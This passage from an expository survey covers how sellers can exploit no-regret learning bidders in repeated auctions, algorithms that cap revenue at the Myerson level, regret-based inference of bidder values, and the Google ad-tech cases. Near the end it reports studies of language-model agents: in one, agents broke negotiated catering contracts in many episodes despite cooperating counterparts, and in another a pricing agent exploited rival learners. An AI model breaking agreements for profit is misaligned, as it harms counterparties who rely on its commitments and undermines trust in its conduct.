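The buyer's payoff u is the value of the items it wins minus R. This payoff is concave in the shares, because each further slice of values at which the buyer wins is worth less than the slices above it. (As a function of the bids themselves it need not be concave, which is why earlier work could not apply gradient methods so easily.) The gradient, the list of rates at which u changes with each share, has three kinds of entry:

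- 0 for bids below bᵢ, which lose anyway,
- w − bᵢ for bᵢ itself, because a slightly larger share would add a win at value w and price bᵢ, and
- −d for each higher bid, which only raises the price.

Multiplying each entry by its share and adding up gives

Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂u/∂sⱼ = sᵢ(w − bᵢ) − d · Σ_{j>i} sⱼ = w · sᵢ − R.

The product w · sᵢ is what the seller would earn by posting a price of w, so it is at most Mye(D).

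An algorithm that learns from gradients uses the left side as its score for the round. By this identity, the score equals the value of the items won minus the payments, with every item valued at w, the lowest winning value. In the example, with a reserve of 1/4, the seller earns 0.7 · 1/4 + 0.5 · 1/4 = 0.30, more than the Myerson revenue of 0.25. The buyer's true payoff is 0.155, but its score is 0.7 · 0.3 − 0.30 = −0.09.

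Always bidding zero scores exactly zero, so an algorithm with no regret on these scores must finish with a total of at least −o(T). Hence, in expectation,

total revenue ≤ Σₜ (w · sᵢ in round t) + o(T) ≤ Mye(D) · T + o(T).

The bid of zero also gave the original ceiling on revenue, the full welfare, which counts each item at its actual value to the buyer. Counting each item at the lowest winning value instead lowers the ceiling to the Myerson revenue.

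The buyer also keeps its ordinary regret low. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so regret measured by true payoffs is at most the regret measured by the scores.

### From gradient ascent to any no-regret algorithm

Kumar and colleagues found this identity but used it only for online gradient ascent on the shares. If the shares moved continuously, the score would be the rate at which ½ · Σⱼ sⱼ² grows, so the seller could earn more than Mye(D) only while this quantity was falling. Because it lies between 0 and K/2, the seller's total gain over Mye(D) could not exceed K/2. With one step per auction, the limit rises to √(2KT), or about 0.014 per round for K = 100 positive bids and T = 1,000,000 rounds.

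A step can move the shares outside their permitted range, for instance above 1. The "agile" version of the algorithm corrects them and continues from the corrected point. The "lazy" version keeps an uncorrected running total and corrects only when it has to bid. Kumar and colleagues attributed the protection to the agile version's shorter memory, since the lazy version is mean-based when a buyer runs it separately for each value.

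Zhao proved that the short memory is unnecessary. Zhao uses the share of values assigned to each separate bid (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the example). Any no-regret algorithm is strategically robust if its rewards are the gradient with respect to these shares, and this includes the lazy version and exponential weights. The shares add up to 1, so exponential weights can use its probabilities as the shares.

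This seems to contradict the earlier finding that exponential weights pays nearly its full value to a patient seller. The two-phase auction shows how both can be true. There are two bids, 0 and 1, and the algorithm now keeps a single total for bidding 1 instead of one total per value. (Zhao assumes a continuous distribution, but spreading each of the three values over a tiny interval makes no real difference.)

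In the free rounds, the buyer soon wins at every value. The lowest winning value is 1/4, so the total rises by 1/4 per round and reaches 1,250 after 5,000 of 10,000 rounds. It then falls by 3/4 per round and reaches zero at round 6,667. By then the algorithm bids 1 on half of the value distribution, so it has dropped the value of 1/4 altogether. With the learning rate of 0.0083 used earlier, it takes about 260 more rounds to drop the value of 1/2. After that the lowest winning value is 1, equal to the price, and the total stops falling.

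The seller earns roughly 2,420, compared with about 3,170 against exponential weights that runs a separate copy for each value. Both learners give old and new rounds equal weight. But the separate copy for a value of 1/2 credits each free item at 1/2 and enters the paid phase with a total of 2,500, enough to keep it buying to the end. The learner with a single total credits the same item at 1/4, so it enters the paid phase with half as large a total for the seller to use up.

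Zhao leaves open whether agile gradient ascent is safe in first-price auctions when the buyer runs a separate copy of it for each value. A proof that it is safe would have to rely on something other than the shares.

### Other auction formats and several bidders

Zhao's theorem covers several bidders, and the seller may change the format every round, even in response to the bidding rules. The format needs to satisfy only monotonicity and voluntary participation. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves qualify, as does the two-phase auction.

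In place of the posted price w, the proof uses an imaginary auction for each round. It allocates the item just as the real auction and the current bidding rules would, but charges the payments that make truthful reporting optimal. If the real auction has a definite winner, for example, the winner pays the lowest value at which it would still have won. With several bidders, the identity becomes

seller's revenue − revenue of the imaginary auction = sum over bidders of (score of always bidding 0 − actual score).

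The imaginary auction is truthful, so it earns at most the Myerson revenue. The right side, added up over all rounds, is at most the sum of the bidders' regrets. A bidder who uses exponential weights with K positive bids has regret of order √(T log K), and no algorithm can improve on that order. If all n bidders use exponential weights, the seller earns at most Mye · T plus an amount of order n√(T log K).

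### Why ordinary regret is not enough

Cai, Luo and colleagues independently proved the result for a single buyer in first-price auctions in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026). They also show that low regret on true payoffs is not enough, even for a buyer that uses one rule for all values. Their example, taken from Kumar and colleagues, is a reserve that falls from 1/4 to 1/8 halfway through.

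In the second half, the buyer lowers its bid to 1/8 at values up to 1/2 but still bids 1/4 at higher values. It earns about 0.186 per round, while the best fixed rule would have earned 0.176, so its regret is negative. Yet the seller earns 9/64 per round, more than the Myerson revenue of 8/64. In the first half, revenue equals the number of items won times the lowest winning value, so the score is zero. In the second half, revenue is 5/32 per round, but that product is only 4/32. The total score is −T/64, equal in size to the seller's extra revenue.

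A learning rule limits the seller's revenue as long as the buyer's total score keeps up with that of always bidding zero. Cai, Luo and colleagues therefore use an existing method to combine exponential weights with the rule "always bid 0". The combination falls behind the zero rule by at most a constant and behind exponential weights by at most order √(T log T). The seller's total gain over the Myerson revenue is then at most a constant, however long the game lasts, and the buyer's regret is only slightly higher than with exponential weights alone.

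### When the buyer does not know its own distribution

The shares depend on how the advertiser's values are distributed, which the advertiser may not know even when it knows what today's page view is worth. Kumar and colleagues handle this by running gradient ascent as if values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The algorithm then moves the value thresholds at which the bid changes, lowering the threshold for the bid that would just have won and raising those for all higher bids. The seller's extra revenue is at most 2K√(f̄T), where f̄ is the highest density of the true distribution and can be very large if values cluster tightly.

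Cai, Luo and colleagues instead estimate the distribution from the values the buyer has seen so far. If the estimate is too high, its Myerson revenue could exceed that of the true distribution, which would raise the cap on the seller. They therefore move a small share of the estimated distribution down to zero, just enough to make the estimate very unlikely to overstate the buyer's values. For a game of a million rounds and a 1% risk of failure, this share is about 3% after 10,000 rounds. The correction shrinks as the buyer sees more values, and it adds order √(T log(T/δ)) to both regret and revenue, where δ is now the risk of failure.

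The table compares the limits on what a seller can gain from one buyer. The last column ignores constant factors and assumes ten possible values for the first rule, 100 positive bids, f̄ = 1 and a failure risk of 1%.

| Learning rule | Must the buyer know D? | Auctions covered | Order of the seller's extra revenue | Per round at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating lower values | Only the possible values | Any with a free bid of zero | m · T^(3/4) | 0.32 |
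| Gradient ascent on shares | Yes | First-price | √(KT) | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent as if values were evenly spread | No | First-price | K√(f̄T) | 0.1 |
| Exponential weights on shares | Yes | Monotone, with voluntary participation | √(T log K) | 0.002 |
| Exponential weights with an estimated distribution | No | First-price | √(T log(KT/δ)) | 0.005 |
| Exponential weights combined with always bidding 0 | Yes | First-price | constant | close to 0 |

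Imitating lower values has the weakest guarantee but requires the least information from the platform, because the buyer needs only the outcomes of its own bids. For the other rules, the buyer needs to know what every possible bid would have earned. In a first-price auction, the buyer can work this out from the lowest bid that would have won, which many platforms report.

### Whether a buyer would want such a rule

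A learning rule that caps the seller's revenue is not necessarily the best one for the buyer. In the running example, a mean-based buyer that never overbids keeps more under the falling reserve than a robust buyer would at a fixed price of 1/2 or 1. But a mean-based buyer that is willing to overbid keeps nothing under the full-welfare schedule.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, study this choice for learners without private information. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimiser's. It commits to an algorithm, and the optimiser plays the best plan against it. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every optimiser, up to o(T), and earns more against some optimiser by an amount proportional to T. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

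Exponential weights fails this test in large classes of games, whereas every algorithm with low swap regret passes it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this by representing each algorithm as the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an optimiser can bring about against it. All algorithms with low swap regret share the same set, so an optimiser can achieve the same long-run outcomes against any of them. That set lies inside the set of every other no-regret algorithm.

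Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and they let the optimiser reach additional patterns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a no-regret algorithm whose set of reachable patterns has finitely many flat sides is Pareto-optimal exactly when the patterns worst for the learner are the same as under low swap regret. A learner with a good guess about the optimiser's payoffs can therefore add patterns that benefit both sides, as some free-fall contracts do, and remain protected if the guess is wrong. In many games, the algorithm that dominates exponential weights is one of these more permissive ones. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues leave games with private information open, so their results do not settle which algorithm a bidder should use.

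### Misreporting to one's own bidding agent

In second-price auctions between learners, an advertiser can gain by entering a false value in its own bidding software. If the software is mean-based, the advertiser can gain this way even without rivals. In the example with reserves of 1/4 and then 1/8, an advertiser could report a value just above 1/4 whenever its true value is above 1/2. Its software would then lower its bid when the reserve fell, and the advertiser would save T/64, which is all of the seller's extra revenue.

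The imitation options remove the gain from understating a value, because a buyer with no regret relative to bidding as if its value were lower gains nothing by reporting the lower value. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for gradient ascent with evenly spread values. With K positive bids and a maximum density of f̄, no misreport gains more than 8K√(f̄T) over T rounds. For two positive bids and a maximum density of 8, as in Cai, Luo and colleagues' version of the example, this limit drops below T/64 only after about 8 million rounds.

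This guarantee takes the competing bids as given, but a false report can also change how rivals learn. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, model the choice of reports as a game among users. Each user reports to a no-regret agent that plays on their behalf, and the user's true payoff depends on how all the agents play. They analyze two firms whose agents choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36 per round.

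Now suppose one firm reports a cost of 3/8. Its agent produces 1/4, more than the firm would want if the rival's output stayed the same. But the rival's agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8, so the misreporting firm earns 1/32. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5, produces 1/5, and earns only 1/50.

A firm that misreports its payoffs in effect commits to a strategy and lets the rival's agent adapt, as an optimiser does when it aims for the Stackelberg value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting can benefit even a user who has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does. In one of their two-by-two games, such a user gets a payoff of 2 by reporting truthfully and close to 3.5 by greatly overstating one of its payoffs.

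## Checking real markets for exposed buyers

A platform records every bid an advertiser makes, but it sees neither the advertiser's value per click nor its bidding algorithm. Anyone checking whether a buyer is exposed has to infer both from the bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer the value by assuming only that the bidder has low regret. Earlier methods assumed that bidders had reached an equilibrium, which is hard to believe in a market where new campaigns start every day.

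### From bids to regret

The method applies to search auctions, where advertisers bid for positions on a results page and pay per click. It assumes that the value per click, v, stays the same throughout. The analyst picks an alternative bid b′ and replays the recorded auctions as if the advertiser had always bid b′ while its rivals bid as they did. Let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in clicks won and ΔC(b′) the change in cost. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, the switch cannot have gained it more than ε, so

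v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

The analyst repeats this for every possible bid. A bid that would have won more clicks puts an upper limit on v, and one that would have won fewer puts a lower limit on it. Suppose an advertiser's actual bids won 10 clicks per hour at a cost of 5, and there are two alternatives:

| Fixed bid | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour | ΔP | ΔC | Limit on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
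| Low | 9 | 3 | −1 | −2 | v ≥ 2 − ε |
| High | 12 | 8 | 2 | 3 | v ≤ 1.5 + ε/2 |

With ε = 0, the value would have to be at least 2 and at most 1.5, so no value is consistent with zero regret. The limits first meet at ε = 1/3, where v = 5/3. At that value, either fixed bid would have earned the advertiser 12 per hour. It earned 11.67, so its regret is 2.8% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

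Nekipelov and colleagues call all the consistent pairs of value and regret the "rationalizable set", and their estimate is the pair with the smallest relative regret. This method picks the value most favorable to the bidder, so true regret may be higher. The set also has sampling error, which is of order (ln N / N)^(1/3) for N sampled auctions if the click and cost curves are reasonably smooth. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.02 for a million auctions.

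### Regret in real and simulated markets

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from Bing. They chose nine accounts, all in one industry, that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each account had many listings, each of which paired an advertisement with a keyword. In every account, about 30% of listings had regret of practically zero or less. The rest were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, which puts the median listing at about 11%. Bids averaged around 60% of the estimated value.

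The Bing study interprets the listings with higher regret as ones where the algorithm was still learning. That is plausible because an algorithm that updates every hour gets only 168 rounds in a week. With ten possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound for exponential weights is then still 0.23 per round. But bidders that never learn well would also have higher regret, so the Bing data give only modest support for the assumption of low regret.

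In a laboratory, the analyst knows the true values. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016), 120 people competed in groups of five for advertising slots over 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes. In the second half, the players with the highest assigned value did less than 6% worse than they would have with their best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value did more than 50% worse. The low-value players kept overbidding, apparently because playing well meant mostly losing. The regret method estimated values at least as accurately as the equilibrium methods, but all the methods made large errors for these players.

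People bidding for themselves in a real market also had mixed results. In *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) studied estate agents who bought advertising on the property site Zillow, focusing on six markets. Many had high regret relative to their value. Half of the agents did as well as they would have by always following the bid Zillow recommended to them (some because they did follow it), 29% did better and 21% did worse.

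Most of these agents regularly spent their whole budget, which weakens the test. If a higher bid would not have changed total spending, the data put no upper limit on the agent's value. The agents also came to rely on the seller's tool. They used its recommendation for less than half of their bid changes at first, but for nearly all of them after five months. By then, their exposure depended mainly on how Zillow had designed the tool.

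### Why low regret does not reveal exposure

The two-phase auction shows how badly the regret test can mislead. Items are free for the first half of the rounds and then cost 1. A mean-based buyer that always values an item at 1/4 buys in two thirds of the rounds and pays an average of 1/6 per round, which is the full value of what it buys.

An analyst who doesn't know the buyer's value compares this record with the two fixed choices. Always buying would have brought an extra 1/3 of an item per round for an extra payment of 1/3, and never buying would have saved 1/6 per round. Across possible values, regret is smallest at 1/2, where it equals −1/6. The analyst would therefore estimate the buyer's value at twice its true level and conclude that the buyer had done better than any fixed bid, even though the seller had taken the buyer's entire surplus.

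Buyers that use the protective rules also pass the test, because those rules guarantee low regret too. The test therefore cannot distinguish a buyer that pays its full value from one that limits the seller to the Myerson revenue.

Measuring regret over short periods helps if the buyer's value is known. Nisan and Noti compute "momentary regret", which compares each minute's bids with the best fixed bid for that minute. In the two-phase auction, the advertiser could see that it lost 3/4 on every purchase after the price rise. An outsider could not, because a buyer with a value of 1 would have been indifferent at that price and could reasonably have made the same purchases. Outsiders need independent evidence of value, such as the profit on sales that followed a click.

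The measure of payoff may also be wrong. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) reduced their median error in predicting bids on Bing from 9.3% to 7.8% by assuming that advertisers also aim for a certain level of visibility. Apparent regret may therefore be money that an advertiser willingly spends on being seen.

### A test for long memory

A price rise can reveal how a buyer uses its past payoffs. Suppose the price is p₀ for n rounds and then rises to p₁, which is above the buyer's value v. A mean-based buyer builds up a total of n · (v − p₀) and then loses p₁ − v per round, so it keeps buying for about

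n · (v − p₀) / (p₁ − v)

more rounds. The analyst doesn't need to know v, because doubling the cheap phase should double the delay whatever the value is. For a buyer with a value of 1/2 and a price that rises from 0 to 1, the delays are as follows:

| Buyer | After 1,000 free rounds | After 2,000 | After 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Memory fades over 1,000 rounds | 490 | 623 | 684 |
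| Reviews its bids every 500 rounds | up to 500 | up to 500 | up to 500 |

A single price rise would not be enough, since all three buyers keep buying for a while afterward. The seller has to vary how long the low price lasts across randomly chosen accounts.

A buyer that never overbids stops bidding as soon as the price exceeds its value, but it can still be tested in the same way by cutting the reserve price. If its value is 1 and the reserve falls from 1/2 to 1/4 after n rounds, a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1/2 for another 2n rounds. The test should also skip the buyer's first rounds, since it may not be mean-based yet. The bidders modeled in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, for example, start by bidding at random regardless of their value and become mean-based only afterwards.

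Nobody appears to have published such a test on real advertisers. The closest evidence on memory comes from Noti and Syrgkanis, who used two weeks of data on thousands of Bing bidders and 13 keywords. They reserved one keyword for tuning. They fitted several learning rules to each bidder's hourly bids and compared how well the rules predicted later bids. They repeated the comparison on days when a bidder's daytime bids were clearly higher than its night bids.

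| Rule for predicting the next bid | Average error, ordinary conditions | Average error, after a shift in bids |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in the last two bids, ignoring payoffs | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Small step in the direction that would have raised the last payoff | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best fixed bid over the whole history | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The third rule is the closest to mean-based learning. It predicted better than a reply to the last hour alone and better than a version whose memory faded over about ten hours, so bidders seem to use more than their latest results. But in ordinary conditions it did much worse than small steps. Adding a penalty for large changes to the last-hour rule cut its error from 27.4% to 11.8%, which suggests that the main pattern in these data is that bids move gradually. A seller could not tell from these results whether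 a long period of low prices would keep bidders paying.

### A change of format on a real exchange

When an auction changes from second-price to first-price, bidders have a reason to lower their bids, and how quickly they do so gives some evidence of how they learn. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied four such changes on the ad exchange Xandr between 2017 and 2020. They compared publishers that switched with others that had not yet switched. The average price per advertisement sold jumped by 25% to 70%. After the three later changes, the increase tended to fade over 30 to 60 days. The size of this reversal depends on the statistical method, and one method finds no significant jump after the last change.

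In three of the four changes, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for those who used other algorithms. Goke and colleagues also cite a study of another platform, which found that bids for about half of the advertisements had not fallen enough three months after a switch.

The publishers in the later changes had used second-price auctions for more than two and a half years, and 60 days is only about 6% of that time. A mean-based buyer could still have adjusted this fast, because bidding slightly below one's value costs little in a second-price auction and can gain a lot in a first-price one. If the gain after the switch was 16 times the earlier cost, a buyer that weighted its whole history equally would have needed about 60 days. Advertisers may equally have reset their software when they heard about the change. The data contain only daily revenue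 and sales for each publisher-bidder pair, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. They do show that sellers can earn more for weeks after a rule change because buyers are slow to adjust.

### Language-model agents

Some language models achieve low regret in simple settings. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested them on repeated games and on sequences of linear losses, and in many of these tests regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. However, after each round the models saw how every possible action would have turned out, which is more than bidders usually learn in an auction.

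In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o, now an old model, showed no sign of learning over 15 rounds. Their average deviation from the optimal bid in first-price auctions, on a scaled measure, was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. Second-price auctions gave a similar result. A period of low prices would not draw in a bidder that never adjusts, but such a bidder would keep overpaying after a cut in the reserve price. Fifteen rounds are also too few to test a schedule that needs thousands.

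*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares language-model agents with two standard learning algorithms in an auction where preferences suddenly shift. It reports that the language-model agents revise their bids only weakly after the shift. They may be relying on old results, as a mean-based learner does, or they may not have noticed the change.

A language model can also do the exploiting. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a language-model pricing agent earned more than a competitor using EXP3, which is mean-based with suitable settings. It also took advantage of competitors that followed simple rules, such as always undercutting the last price. This is the closest result to an automated agent exploiting a learner, but it concerns rival sellers, and the higher profit does not show that the agent deliberately built up EXP3's totals and then used them.

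For contracts, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier, then carry it out over several weeks with uncertain prices and deliveries (*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*). The agents broke their agreements in 16% to 90% of episodes, even though their counterparts cooperated. Instructions or incentives against breaching reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Agents this ready to break a contract for profit seem unlikely to keep working for thousands of rounds after their pay stops, as a free-fall contract requires, but the experiment did not test that.

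None of these studies tested whether a language-model agent would overpay or work for nothing when the auction rules or pay changed over time.

### What the Google cases established

Sellers have changed auction rules to raise revenue. According to Goke and colleagues, publishers using second-price auctions sometimes saw a gap of as much as 70% between the two highest bids, and they adopted software that adjusted reserve prices in real time to capture some of it. Advertisers complained that these reserves were suspiciously close to the highest bid, and some suspected that publishers set them after seeing the bids. Setting reserves this way would exploit truthful bidders, whether or not they learn.

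Two United States cases against Google produced firmer evidence about prices and rules. In the search case, the court found in August 2024 that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text advertisements. Trial slides in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote this passage, along with a finding that advertisers now receive less information about the searches that trigger their advertisements and can no longer opt out of keyword matching. Having less information makes it harder for an advertiser to work out what another bid would have earned.

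Google's violation was unlawfully maintaining its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's (2025) summary of its earlier decision. A monopolist can charge high prices even to perfectly rational bidders, so the finding on prices is not evidence of how advertisers learn.

The advertising technology case, in which a court in Virginia ruled against Google in April 2025, dealt more directly with reserve prices. According to the timeline in PPC Land's *Court rules Google monopolized digital ad tech markets*, Google's Project Poirot began adjusting bids in 2017 in ways that favored Google's exchange over rivals, and in 2019 its Unified Pricing Rules restricted publishers' ability to set higher reserve prices for Google's exchange than for others.

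Both sides later proposed to end the pricing rules. In May, Google (2025) offered to withdraw them and to let publishers set different reserves for different exchanges and buying tools. It also offered not to rebuild "first look" and "last look", which had let its exchange buy before rivals or see their best price before bidding. In September, the US Department of Justice (2025) filed a proposed judgment that would require Google to drop the rules and not bring them back.

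These documents concern market power and the treatment of rival exchanges. They do not show that Google timed its rules to exploit bidders' learning algorithms, and there appears to be no published evidence that any platform has done so.

Ending the pricing rules could make such a schedule easier to run. A publisher can already change a common reserve over time, but the change also affects buyers that adapt quickly. With a separate reserve for each buying tool, the publisher could apply a falling reserve to the tool whose bids adjust to it most slowly.
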